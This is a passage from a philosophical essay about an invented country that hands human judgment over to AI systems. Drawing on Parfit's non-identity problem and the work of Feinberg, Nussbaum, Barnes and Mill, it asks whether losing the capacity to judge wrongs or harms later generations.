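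The invented country is a milder version of the same case, because its people agreed to give up judging and suffered little from it. Someone who applied Torres's reasoning would count only the magistrates' grief and the girl's lost schooling. Someone with a further-loss view might also count the permanent absence of judging. A counterpart of the pro-extinctionist could even welcome that absence, because human judges have sent so many people to the gallows.

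But the best-known further-loss argument does not apply to the invented country. Some philosophers think extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. By one estimate that Torres cites, there could be at least 10<sup>58</sup> future people, most of them living in computer simulations. The invented country has not prevented any happy lives, so on this argument it has lost nothing. Some less popular arguments do apply. One is that extinction would end art, science and other things worth having for their own sake. Another, close to Hans Jonas's view, is that human beings may be the only creatures in the universe who can choose on the basis of right and wrong. If that is why our survival matters, a human race that survived but never made such choices would have lost much of what made it worth saving.

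Johann Frick comes closest to supplying an argument of this kind. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has final value, and that the right response is to try to keep it going rather than to make as many happy people as possible. This can explain what is bad about extinction beyond the number of deaths. As Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, many of them horribly and too soon, but others will survive them.

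Frick's argument fits the survival of humanity better than the survival of judging, because the people of the invented country are alive and have children. It would apply to judging only if judging is part of what we value in humanity. *‘Humanity’* points out that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity would consist in but gives no positive answer, and suggests that most people don't think of humanity as just all the human beings alive. Some writers on extinction define humanity very broadly. Torres cites Nick Bostrom's definition of it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would allow machines to replace every human being without humanity going extinct. On that definition, the systems of the invented country might carry on humanity's judging too. Anyone who finds this unsatisfactory probably values human judging because of its place in human lives, which makes it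 harder to say that its loss is bad for no one in particular.

### Better decisions and saved lives

Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and engineering firms employed people to do long calculations by hand. Machines now do this work faster and with fewer mistakes. Some of those people must have minded losing their jobs, but hardly anybody thinks the world is worse because people no longer do the calculations. The invented country's systems also decide better than people did, so perhaps the end of human judgment is no loss either.

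Cohen would reply that we still have reason to regret losing something when a better thing replaces it. But nobody should regret exchanging one ten-dollar bill for another, as Nebel notes, or swapping a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one. So it matters whether human judgment can be replaced without regret, as a banknote can, and the answer probably varies. Deciding whether a driver overstayed at a parking meter is a means to an end, so there is nothing to regret if a machine does it correctly.

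A daughter's decision about her dying father's care is different. She may want what is best for him, and a machine may be better than she is at working out what that is. But she is also deciding what she is prepared to stand by, and nobody else can do that for her. If she puts the question to her phone and follows the answer without thinking, her father may get better care, but she will not have made a decision. This is the most convincing case of something that better results don't replace. The daughter herself may also have missed something important, so the case supports the person-affecting view as much as the impersonal one.

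Lives are harder to set aside. Suppose that handing medical decisions to the systems saves 2,000 patients a year. It would be monstrous to let those patients die so that doctors could go on exercising their judgment. Cohen's bias is not absolute, and nothing in the other accounts makes a practice worth that many lives. *Saving Lives or Saving Stones?* (Matthes 2018) examines a claim often made by people who want to protect heritage in wartime, that protecting people and protecting heritage are two sides of the same coin. The same claim about doctors' judgment is plainly false if a machine would save more patients.

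Impersonal bads can still matter. Many people think a government should spend something on protecting a deep-sea species that nobody will ever see, even though the money could have gone to a hospital. More importantly, the invented country could have saved nearly all of the 2,000 patients by handing over medicine alone. It handed over sentencing mainly to make sentences more consistent, and people stopped settling their own moral questions largely because asking the systems was easier. If judging has even a modest value for its own sake, that value could outweigh convenience, though not the patients' lives.

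## Future people who would not exist without the loss

By the sixtieth year, everyone in the invented country younger than about fifty belongs to the third group, the people conceived after the change. If their lives are poorer without judging, the loss is bad for millions of people. They might ask the surviving voters of the tenth year why they did this. The voters could reply that none of the people complaining would have been born if they had voted no, which is a strange answer but hard to fault.

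### Why large choices change who is born

The reply depends on the fact that everyone grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm cell, neither of which lives long. Parfit (1984), in "The Non-Identity Problem", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, therefore defends a "Time-Dependence Claim", roughly that a person would never have existed if her parents had not conceived her when they did. If they had waited three months, they might have had a daughter and given her the same name and the same bedroom, but she would have been somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* adds that even a split-second delay would probably have led to a different sperm cell fertilizing the egg.

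Small events can shift conceptions by that much. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Other events change who has children with whom. By 2014 the European Union's Erasmus programme had sent more than three million students abroad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the programme may have produced over a million babies, most of whom would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

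The effects spread because each new child goes on to change how other people spend their time, for example by distracting, employing or marrying them. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. A couple of centuries after a major policy is adopted, there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

The referendum is a policy of this kind. Once the law faculties close their sentencing seminars, two students who would have met in one do not meet. A couple who would have argued until midnight about whether to move his mother into a home ask a phone instead and go to bed at ten.

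### Depletion and the referendum

In Parfit's best-known case, a community must choose between two policies for its natural resources. Under Depletion, people live slightly better for two centuries than they would under Conservation, and then much worse for many centuries, though their lives are still worth living. Depletion seems clearly wrong. But the people who live in the worse centuries would not have existed under Conservation, so Depletion does not make them worse off, and the people who live before them benefit from it.

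The referendum can have the same structure. Suppose that in the two-hundredth year a life without judging has a welfare of 80 and a life with it 90, on a scale where anything above zero is worth living. Here we drop the earlier assumption that the two countries are equally happy, and we assume that being able to judge makes a life go better, which needs its own argument. Ten million people are alive that year whichever way the vote went, but which people they are depends on the vote. Ruth exists only if the country votes yes, and Hugo exists only if it votes no.

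| Person | Welfare if the country votes yes | Welfare if the country votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80 | Never exists |
| Hugo | Never exists | 90 |
| The girl who was eight at the vote | 80 | 90 |

The vote made Ruth worse off only if she would otherwise have had something better. She would not have had Hugo's 90, because that life was never going to be hers. Some philosophers think that a good life is better for someone than no life, and others think that the two cannot be compared. Ruth has lost nothing on either view. Hugo has no complaint either, because he does not exist, and no one else who is alive in that year, or might have been, has a complaint.

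This is the non-identity problem. The voters seem to have had some reason not to choose a future of 80s over a future of 90s. But if nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone, it is hard to say what that reason was.

### Whom the argument leaves out

The third row of the table is different because the girl would have existed without the vote. If the change takes her from 90 to 80, it makes her worse off, just as a bad school or a broken leg would. The same is true of a child already in the womb on the day of the vote, and of anyone conceived later who would have been born either way. This last group is probably small, because the timing of a conception changes so easily. But the argument is only probabilistic, and it does not apply to the people in that group.

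It also excuses only choices made before a person's conception. Take a boy born in the eleventh year, who probably owes his existence to the referendum. When he is nine, his school decides not to teach him to weigh reasons, although half the staff could still do it. The school cannot defend this decision by saying that he would not otherwise have existed, because he already exists when it is made. So some members of the third group may have an ordinary complaint against the adults who brought them up, even if they have none against the voters. The non-identity problem is hardest to avoid for people like Ruth, who was born after the last adult who could have taught her had died. Everyone who might have preserved the skill of judging for her acted before her conception.

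### Worse, but not worse for anyone

Parfit holds that a choice can be bad without being bad for anyone. Woollard explains in *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* that Parfit would replace person-affecting principles with an impersonal principle of beneficence. According to the lecture notes *Derek Parfit, Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the central idea is that when the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who do live are worse off than others would have been.

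On this principle, ten million lives at 80 are worse than ten million at 90, no matter whose lives they are. This impersonal bad differs from the loss of something with final value because it concerns only how well people live. If judging added nothing to anybody's life, both futures would be equally good on this principle, even though someone might still regret the end of judging for its own sake.

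The comparison is harder if the numbers differ, as they probably would. Suppose that people who no longer agonise over decisions have more children, so that a yes vote leads to twelve million people at 80 instead of ten million at 90. Total welfare would then be 960 million rather than 900 million, so if we add up welfare, the country ought to give up judging. But the same method would favour an enormous population with lives barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". Taking the average instead favours keeping human judgment, but it would also imply that a couple shouldn't have a very happy child if everyone else happened to be happier still. Parfit called the theory that would avoid such results "Theory X", and he went on looking for it. The narrow principle may still be right about equal numbers, even if nobody knows how to extend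 it.

Parfit also held that whether a choice affects who exists makes no difference to what we ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two medical programmes, only one of which can have funding. One would find and treat a condition in foetuses. The other would find the condition in women before they conceived and advise them to wait two months, by which time it would have gone. Both would prevent the same handicap equally often, but only the first would make particular children better off. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile.

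If Parfit was right, the voters had as much reason to care about the ten points missing from Ruth's life as about the ten missing from the girl's. The non-identity problem would then not weaken the case for keeping human judgment. But only the girl could say that the voters had failed *her*. For the third group, then, his answer implies that the loss makes the world worse without wronging anyone.

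### Violating a right without making anyone worse off

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that a choice can violate a person's rights without leaving that person worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example in which a ticket agent refuses to sell Smith an airline ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his rights. Axel Gosseries similarly allows for "harmless wrongs" in *What is Intergenerational Justice?* (2024).

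Smith was alive before the agent refused him, but Ruth would not exist without the vote. Gregory Kavka describes a case closer to hers. A couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and give it at birth to a rich man as a slave. Without the contract they would not have had this child, and the child's life, though hard, is worth living. Surely the child can still complain about them. A natural explanation is that everyone has a right not to be born into slavery, and that the couple violated it.

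Parfit objected that someone in this position may be glad to be alive and not regret what was done. Perhaps we should then treat her as having waived her right, much as we assume that an unconscious patient would agree to urgent heart surgery, and regard the violation as only technical. But the comparison with surgery is weak. We presume the patient's consent because he needs help before anyone can ask him, whereas Ruth needed nothing before she existed. She can also speak for herself later, and she could coherently be glad that she was born and still resent the people who arranged for her to grow up as she did. David Velleman similarly denies that a child who is glad to be born has waived its "birthright".

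Theories that judge acts by their outcomes have difficulty explaining this resentment. *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg 2015) points out that such theories can often explain why choices like Depletion are wrong, since the results are worse overall, but can hardly explain how those choices wrong anyone. A theory that includes claims people make on one another, as Darwall's does, has more resources for explaining this.

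A harder objection is that rights of this kind may imply that too many people have done wrong. Suppose a couple are slaves, cannot escape, and know that any child of theirs will be a slave. It would be harsh to say that they wrong the child by having it. Similarly, parents in the fiftieth year of the invented country know that their baby will never learn to judge, and it is hard to blame them for having it. A defender of Ruth's right can answer that she holds it against those who could have given her a different upbringing or kept one available, not against everyone who had a part in her birth. She would then hold it against the voters but not her parents. However, this makes it a right to a certain kind of upbringing rather than a right against being born, and someone still has to show that people have such a right.

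### Duties to whoever comes next

"The next generation" will be Ruth's contemporaries if the country votes yes and Hugo's if it doesn't. People often say that a policy will leave the next generation worse off, as though it would be the same people either way. Parfit doubted that doing something to one group could be wrong merely because a happier group would have fitted the same description.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory may express the thought better. On this theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it, and someone who acts against a person's reasonable objection wrongs that person. Rahul Kumar argues that contractualists do not need to know who that person is. We can work out what employers owe their employees without knowing who will fill either role, and an employer who breaks these duties wrongs whichever employee has the job. In the same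 way, the voters might have owed it to whoever grew up after them not to let judging die out. If so, they wronged Ruth, who was one of those people.

In *Contractualism and the Non-Identity Problem*, Finneron-Burns (2016) defends the similar view that we owe justification to people who will exist but not to people who merely might have existed. The voters would therefore owe a justification to Ruth but not to Hugo. Finneron-Burns also argues that we could not justify creating people with lives barely worth living by pointing out that they would not otherwise exist. That seems right, but Ruth's life at 80 is far better than barely worth living, so she needs some other ground for objecting.

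Martin (2024) raises this difficulty in *Navigating Nonidentity*. If the objection belongs to a *type* of person, such as "future person", contractualism becomes a theory of what we owe to types rather than to people. If it belongs to Ruth, she must object on her own behalf, and she has no reason of her own to prefer a future without her.

Martin gives the example of a painful disease with two treatments. Treatment A works better but is expensive, and treatment B works less well. For medical reasons, different patients would qualify for each. A patient who can only ever have B badly wants it, but describing everyone simply as a "future patient" hides this and makes it seem that everyone has reason to object to B. Likewise, describing Ruth as "a person who grows up after the vote" leaves out that she would not have grown up at all if the vote had gone the other way.

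Kumar can reply that exposing people to a risk wrongs them even if nothing bad happens, and that we have to judge a risk before we know whom it will affect. Martin accepts that this helps the patients if nobody yet knows which treatment they qualify for, because each of them might then end up with either. Nobody in the invented country's future is in that position, because Ruth at 80 and Hugo at 90 are different people rather than two possible outcomes for the same person.

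This is a serious objection to any complaint that compares the two futures. Martin deliberately leaves aside complaints that make no comparison, and these seem more promising. Ruth could say that anyone who grows up among other people may expect them to teach her to judge, and that her predecessors made this impossible. She would not be claiming that another result would have been better for her. But then contractualism needs what Woodward's answer also needs, a reason to think that people are entitled to such an upbringing.

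A contractualist could also hold that the voters acted wrongly without wronging Ruth. Martin reports that Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, suggests reading contractualism impersonally. This avoids the non-identity problem, but it also means that the third group are no longer victims.

### Accepting the conclusion

David Boonin accepts the conclusion that the other answers try to avoid, that a choice is not wrong if it brings people into existence with lives worth living and makes nobody worse off. He applies this to Depletion and even to the sale of the slave child. He explains our reluctance to agree as a kind of habit. When people are badly off because of what someone did, they would nearly always have been better off without it, and we carry this expectation over to the rare cases where it is false.

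The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have had the difference clearly in mind since Parfit pointed it out, and Depletion still seems wrong to them. That counts against Boonin's explanation, and the case of the slave child counts against his conclusion. But his conclusion is easier to accept about Ruth than about the slave, because she has a good life, nobody owns her, and the people who voted yes were not trying to profit at her expense. Someone who rejects Boonin's general view could still suspect he is right about her.

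If Boonin is right, the third group are not victims, and as far as their welfare is concerned, the vote was not impersonally bad either. Anyone who agrees that the vote did not wrong them but still regrets it on their account would have to appeal to the final value of judging or to some other impersonal value, and Boonin's reasons for his answer leave little room for that.

### Whether people can have rights before they exist

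Another objection to Ruth's claim would apply even if she had been certain to exist whatever the voters did. She did not exist in the tenth year, and it may seem that someone who does not exist cannot have rights. Richard De George, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that future generations cannot now be the bearers "of anything, including rights".

Joel Feinberg argued in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) that we can have duties to future people without knowing who they will be. We don't know who will be living here in five hundred years, but we know that they will need soil and clean air and that we can spoil both. If we can tell that shadowy figures in the distance are human, we have a duty not to throw bombs at them, even if we don't know who they are or how many there are. Feinberg called the rights of future people contingent, because they depend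 on those people coming to exist. Nobody has a right to be brought into existence. He thought that if everyone alive freely agreed to have no more children, the end of humanity would be a tragedy but would violate no one's rights.

The voters of the invented country kept having children. These successors have interests, so on Feinberg's account the vote could have violated their rights. Oddly, a generation that has children and lets judging die out may therefore wrong a great many future people, even though a generation that ends humanity by agreement may wrong none.

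It remains unclear when the wrong happens. In *On Future Generations’ Future Rights*, Gosseries (2008) defends future rights for future people, and on this view a duty can bind us now although the matching right will exist only later. In *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, Floris (2026) objects that this makes whether we wrong future people depend on luck. Suppose people now refuse to act on climate change for trivial benefits, and a later generation happens to solve the problem. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged the people of the distant future, and did so when it decided. He therefore gives future people rights in the present as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. These rights are weaker than ours, because being likely to become a person matters only because being a person does. But they can still outweigh ours if much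 more is at stake for future people than for us.

Gosseries's view seems easier to accept. If a man leaves broken glass on a woodland path and a child born the following year cuts her foot on it at the age of six, he has wronged her, and it does not seem to matter that she had no rights when he dropped it. If someone clears the glass away before anyone is hurt, we can call the man careless without claiming that he wronged a child. Floris has to say that the voters would still have wronged the people of the two-hundredth year if an asteroid had killed everyone in the eleventh, but it is hard to see whose complaint that would be, since those people would never have lived.

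Defenders of the will theory of rights, which holds that a right is control over someone else's duty, have a further reason for doubt. In the tenth year, Ruth could not have released the voters from a duty or held them to it, and by the time she can speak they are dead. For will theorists such as Steiner, she therefore has no right against them. On the interest theory, she may have one if her interests are weighty enough.

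None of this removes the non-identity problem. Unlike a six-year-old with a cut foot, who would have been better off without the glass, Ruth would not have been better off without the vote. Floris falls back on Kumar's argument here and so faces the same difficulties.

### The right that Ruth would need

On the rights-based answers, members of the third group are victims only if the vote violated a right they have. It did not violate a right to a decent life. Bonnie Steinbock, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that parents can wrong a child by having it if its life will fall below a decent minimum, which includes being able to feel pleasure, learn and have relationships with other people. Ruth can do all of this. Other philosophers redefine harm so that we harm people by bringing them into existence below some threshold of well-being, even if they could not have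 existed above it. But at 80 Ruth is above any ordinary threshold. She may be better off than the voters were, since the systems have improved medicine and made sentencing more consistent.

So the right has to be more specific, a right to be raised as someone who can judge. A slave child can complain of being owned even if his owner is kind and feeds him well, because he has a right to freedom and not to a certain amount of welfare. Ruth's right would likewise have to hold however well the systems decided for her. But we can say what is wrong with slavery without comparing the slave's life with anyone else's. Ruth has no master, and it is not obvious that anyone has done anything to her, so her complaint still needs explaining.

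Velleman's remark that life is a "predicament" for which children need to be well equipped suggests one possible ground for the right. In an ordinary country, someone who cannot weigh reasons or stand by a decision is badly equipped for almost everything. In the invented country, Ruth can get through her whole life without having to do either, much as most people now get through theirs without being able to light a fire with flint. If she is still badly equipped, that must be because being unable to judge is bad for her even though she never needs or wants to judge.

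## Whether it harms people never to have had a capacity

We can more easily ask whether being unable to judge is bad for someone if that person would have existed anyway. Suppose the eight-year-old girl has a brother, Felix, who is three weeks old on the day of the referendum. He is already alive, so the non-identity problem does not arise. But unlike his sister, he has not begun to argue about punishments, and nobody ever teaches him to. At forty he is healthy and sociable, and he asks his phone about anything difficult. If the vote harmed him, it did so without taking away a capacity he already had.

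### Worse off or badly off

A magistrate who has to stop judging loses work she was good at. Her distress does not show that a life without judging is bad in itself, since it hurts to lose almost anything a life is built around. Similarly, Elizabeth Barnes (2016) argues in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not. Felix never had the capacity to judge, so any harm to him must come from lacking it rather than from losing it.

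Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* describes the comparative account, on which people suffer a harm if and only if they are worse off. The usual comparison is with how someone would otherwise have fared, not with how he was before. A boy whose parents never send him to school hasn't lost the ability to read, but he is worse off than he would have been with schooling. Likewise, the vote harmed Felix if his life would have gone better in a country that voted no.

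His school may have harmed him less than the voters did. If his school had been the only one to keep its lessons, he would have grown up able to weigh reasons, but in a country where he had little to decide and few people to argue with. That might have been only slightly better for him, or even worse if the ability had made him restless.

On the non-comparative account, people are harmed if they are badly off, whatever the alternative was. Seana Shiffrin supports this kind of account with an example in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). A rich man flies over an island and drops cubes of gold, each worth five million dollars, as gifts for the people below. One cube hits a man and breaks his arm. He is better off overall, but the donor has surely harmed him.

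In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) likewise holds that a surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open, and that this is permissible because it prevents something worse. In *Harming as Causing Harm*, Harman (2009) suggests that a bad state is one that is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for the species. The state can be emotional as well as bodily, as in Harman's example of the damage to a child whose fourteen-year-old mother cannot look after him properly.

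It is unclear whether Felix falls below this standard. People cannot read unless someone teaches them, yet an illiterate medieval farmer could be healthy. Judging may be more like speech, since children pick up judgment from the people around them wherever people quarrel and have to explain themselves. A child who never learned to speak would be badly off even if nobody had hurt him. Felix's condition would not become healthy if everyone shared it, just as an epidemic that blinded everyone would not make blindness healthy.

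If the condition is a harm, it is also hard to justify on Harman's view, because preventing a greater harm can justify causing a smaller one, but merely providing benefits cannot. Handing medicine to the systems might be justified by the lives it saved, but dropping the lessons in which children argued about hard cases did not prevent any such harm.

Shiffrin's own account fits Felix's case less well. On that account, roughly, a condition harms someone if it strongly conflicts with what she wills or would rationally will. Felix doesn't mind his condition, so whether it harms him depends on what he would want if he thought about it rationally, which he has never learned to do.

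### What others may have owed him

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have "rights-in-trust", adult rights to run their own lives, which others must save for them until they grow up. A two-month-old cannot walk, but someone who cut off her legs would already violate her right to walk down the pavement. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), Feinberg imagines a trustee who protects these rights partly against the children themselves, so it would not matter if Felix had begged to skip the lessons.

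Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg never established such a right. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs tells us little about future choices, because doing so would be wrong even if she were never going to walk. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it does not matter that he would refuse tomorrow. So the fact that Felix will be entitled to make certain choices at twenty does not by itself bind anyone while he is a baby.

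But much of Millum's argument concerns how many options and skills a child should have. Hardly anyone disputes a weaker right to develop the capacities needed to exercise any rights. Parents or the state would normally owe the child help in developing them, and everyone would owe it to the child not to interfere. Allen Buchanan and colleagues, whom Millum quotes, say that parents must foster the capacity for practical reasoning and judgment.

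The weaker right may guarantee no more of this capacity than Felix already has. He can marry, buy a house and change his religion, and he understands what he is doing each time, although he always takes advice. In a separate article, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that justified claims of this kind can rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. An interest in being able to judge would give Felix a more direct case than a right to an open future would.

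Martha Nussbaum claims that people have such an interest. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she lists ten central capabilities and holds that governments should bring every citizen up to a threshold in each. One is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. Nussbaum gives it a special place because it shapes how people use the others. She thinks governments should make adults able to do these things but not require them to. A person with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is quite different from starving. A retired magistrate who could decide for herself but asks her phone is like someone fasting. Felix is more like someone who is starving but doesn't feel hungry.

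Under John Rawls's theory of justice, the duty falls on citizens as a body, acting through their shared institutions. Rawls says citizens have two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. He thinks they have a fundamental interest in developing and exercising both. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he expects schools to prepare children to be fully cooperating members of society, even when their parents belong to a sect whose members want little to do with the modern world. Felix's sister was developing a sense of justice when she argued with her teacher about punishments, and on this theory the school should have let her continue.

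Rawls and Feinberg both begin with adults who run their own lives, and ask what children need to become like them. In the invented country, adults no longer live that way, and the systems keep the terms of cooperation fair without their help. This change weakens Nussbaum's claim less, because her claim is about what a good human life contains. But someone who doubts that Felix is missing anything will also doubt that practical reason belongs on her list.

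### Singing epics and steering by the stars

In 1935 Avdo Međedović, a singer from what is now Montenegro who could not read, produced an epic of more than 12,000 lines for the American scholar Milman Parry. In 1976 the Micronesian navigator Mau Piailug guided a canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments, using the stars and the swell. Hardly anyone can do either today. Some people regret this, but few think that a school in Leeds harms its pupils, let alone wrongs them, by not teaching them to steer by the stars. If human judgment has become rare in the same way, Felix has no more reason to complain than those pupils do.

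The obvious reply is that people use judgment to decide which other capacities to keep. A woman of thirty can read about Piailug, decide that navigation is worth two years of evenings, and learn it. Felix can't decide this way whether to learn to judge, because weighing the reasons would already be judging.

He could ask his phone whether to learn, though, and by assumption he would get good advice, which might be to learn. So Felix isn't necessarily stuck, unless it matters that he decide for himself. A society can also choose which skills to preserve without everyone taking part. A few hundred competent people could decide whether the navy should keep teaching celestial navigation, which is a reason to train them but not Felix.

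The reply works better for choices about a single life, such as whether to have children or give up the violin. Even if a committee chooses well for Felix, the choice isn't his own. So judgment, unlike navigation, enters into nearly everything a person might care about. Whether its absence is a harm still depends on how much it matters to choose for oneself.

A child in Leeds today who never learns to read is badly off because so much else depends on reading, while a child born before writing existed missed nothing by it. Little may now depend on judgment in the invented country, but adults chose to make it that way when they could still have taught Felix. This gives them more to answer for, although it does not settle how badly off he is.

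### Whether contentment is evidence

Felix would say that he is fine. Philosophers often discount such reports when they suspect an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what a person can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster takes the idea from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Felix's sister fits the fable. At eight she wants to argue about whether her teacher should have kept the whole class in at break. At ten she hears that a system has already decided, and at fourteen she says that arguing about fairness is for little children. She has stopped wanting something she could not have, without learning anything new about arguing. If she had spent those years in a debating club and found it dull, her loss of interest would deserve more respect.

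Felix never wanted the grapes, so he is closer to people who have adjusted to lifelong deprivation, the group that concerns Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. Sen cites a survey taken in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows. There is no reason to think the widows were healthier, and they seem to have expected less.

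A doctor could have examined the widows, but nobody can examine Felix for a lack of judgment without first assuming that he needs it. Marsh (2019) reports in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* that Barnes raises this objection to Nussbaum's idea of adaptive preferences, because calling a disabled person's preference adaptive already assumes that her condition is bad. So adaptation can explain why Felix wouldn't notice a harm, but it can't show that there is one.

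Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. Felix may be right that his life is going well, but his teachers might still have owed him an education he doesn't miss, if children are entitled to one whatever they later want.

The "happy slave" is the usual example of contentment that should not reassure anyone. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) applies it to people living under a benevolent AI. George Fitzhugh, an American defender of slavery, wrote in 1857 that the slaves of the South were the happiest people in the world. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had written in 1845 that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

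That conclusion doesn't help with Felix, who is happy by assumption. A contented slave can still object to being owned, but Felix, like Ruth, has no owner. Fitzhugh was also speaking for people who could rarely publish their own accounts, not reporting what they had told him in safety. Douglass, who had published his account, had already described slaves' lives very differently. This history seems a poor reason to disregard what people say about their own lives.

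In *Agent and Object*, Wieland (2017) describes a closer case, that of women brought up in a closed polygamous sect who have never thought of themselves as free and who identify with their obedience. Drawing on Andrea Westlund, Wieland argues that they lack the readiness to answer for their choices when questioned. Felix lacks it too. When his sister asks why he moved their mother into a home, he can only repeat the advice he received. But much of what is wrong in the sect is that the men use the women for their own ends. The systems aren't using Felix for anything, so it is less certain that his condition harms him.

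### Bad difference or mere difference

Barnes gives the most serious warning against assuming that people are harmed by never having had a capacity. On what Barnes calls the "bad-difference" view, disability by itself makes people worse off, apart from any prejudice or poor provision. Barnes defends the "mere-difference" view, that disability makes people different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. Barnes agrees that some disadvantages would remain in a perfectly just society, since someone with limited mobility still could not run. But having fewer abilities doesn't automatically mean having a worse life. We don't assume, for example, that the swimmer Michael Phelps is better off than we are just because his body can do more.

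The warning rests on a long record of mistakes. In the 1950s, for example, most people dismissed what gay people said about their own lives, which did great harm. There is also evidence that non-disabled people are bad at predicting how satisfied disabled people are. So a strong feeling that disability must be bad does not justify overruling the people who live with it. Someone who has always made her own decisions and finds Felix's life appalling may be making the same mistake.

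Barnes confines the mere-difference view to physical disability, but Carter (2023), in *Minority Minds*, extends a similar approach to mental disability, so the warning may still be relevant even though judging is a mental capacity. What Felix can know matters more. Marsh points out that a woman deaf from birth has great authority on whether she values being deaf, but less on whether hearing would have made her life better, because she has never heard. A hearing person who is sure he would be less happy deaf is guessing too. Likewise, Felix can tell us that he likes his life, but not that judging would have added nothing to it, and a magistrate has no special authority to tell him that it would have.

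Felix differs from the deaf woman in one way. She has weighed her experience and can defend her view of it against people who disagree. If we ask Felix whether he is missing anything important, he will ask his phone, and its answer won't be his testimony. This weakens his comparative claims, but not his report that he enjoys his life. Anyone who dismisses that report because he can't judge is doing what Barnes warns against.

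*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* interprets the view more modestly, as the claim that a person is *likely* to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. The corresponding claim about people who lack the capacity to judge is very plausible today, when most jobs and friendships call for judgment. It is much harder to establish in the invented country, which has removed most occasions for judgment.

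Felix's teachers could not have waited for his testimony, because they had to decide when he was small. He would probably have grown up content either way. In *Removing Disability in Children*, Fritz (2022) argues that Barnes relies on a principle of non-interference that does not suit children, whose interests adults have to protect. That seems right about education, since leaving a child alone also shapes him.

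The teachers could at least have noticed that someone who has learned to judge can still ask a phone, while someone who never learned can't just start judging when the need arises. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu make a similar point about deafness, that a hearing person can learn sign language but a deaf person cannot listen to classical music. Barnes replies that this ignores experiences open only to deaf people. Perhaps Felix has something comparable, an ease that people can't quite recover once they have learned to worry about fairness. But that ease seems minor compared with the ability to choose for himself, and the lessons would have taken little effort in the eleventh year. Teaching him was the safer choice, even for adults who weren't sure that he would otherwise be harmed.

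### Asking people who know both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for such questions: the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. He was confident that such people would not give up their higher faculties for any amount of a pig's satisfaction. If a fool or a pig disagrees, Mill wrote, it is because they "only know their own side of the question".

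In the eleventh year, the invented country has millions of people who seem to qualify, because they judged for decades and then stopped. Most gave up judging gladly, which is some evidence that Felix isn't missing much. Mill's answer to such cases was that people often choose the nearer good out of weakness, and that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily if they don't use it. This may be true of the voters, but anyone could use the same argument to dismiss any verdict they disliked.

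A better answer is that the voters don't know Felix's condition. A retired magistrate who follows her phone's advice still understands the reasons it gives and can tell when they are strange. She knows what it is like to stop judging, but that doesn't tell her what it is like never to have started. The best witness would be someone brought up like Felix who learned to judge at thirty and could say whether learning had been worth the trouble.

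A few people could come to know both sides while there are still adults who can teach them to judge. Some decades after the sixtieth year, nobody is left who has ever judged, so Mill's test can't be applied. Even if everyone alive were content, that wouldn't show that life is better without judging, because they would know only one side. Nor could anyone assume that people who knew both would have preferred to judge. To find out, the country would have had to teach some of Felix's generation to judge as adults, while it still had teachers, and then ask them which they preferred.

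## The view that the loss removes what makes claims possible

Suppose the country never does this, and some centuries later the machines have stopped and nobody is left who can weigh reasons or answer for a decision. A man finds that his neighbour has cut down an apple tree on the man's side of the fence. He is annoyed, but he cannot tell whether the neighbour has treated him badly, and the neighbour could not understand the accusation or defend himself against it. It seems wrong to say only that somebody once violated this man's rights, or to class his situation with the death of a language, because people no longer have claims on one another at all. A third account of what is wrong with the loss starts from this possibility.

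### Claims that nobody can answer

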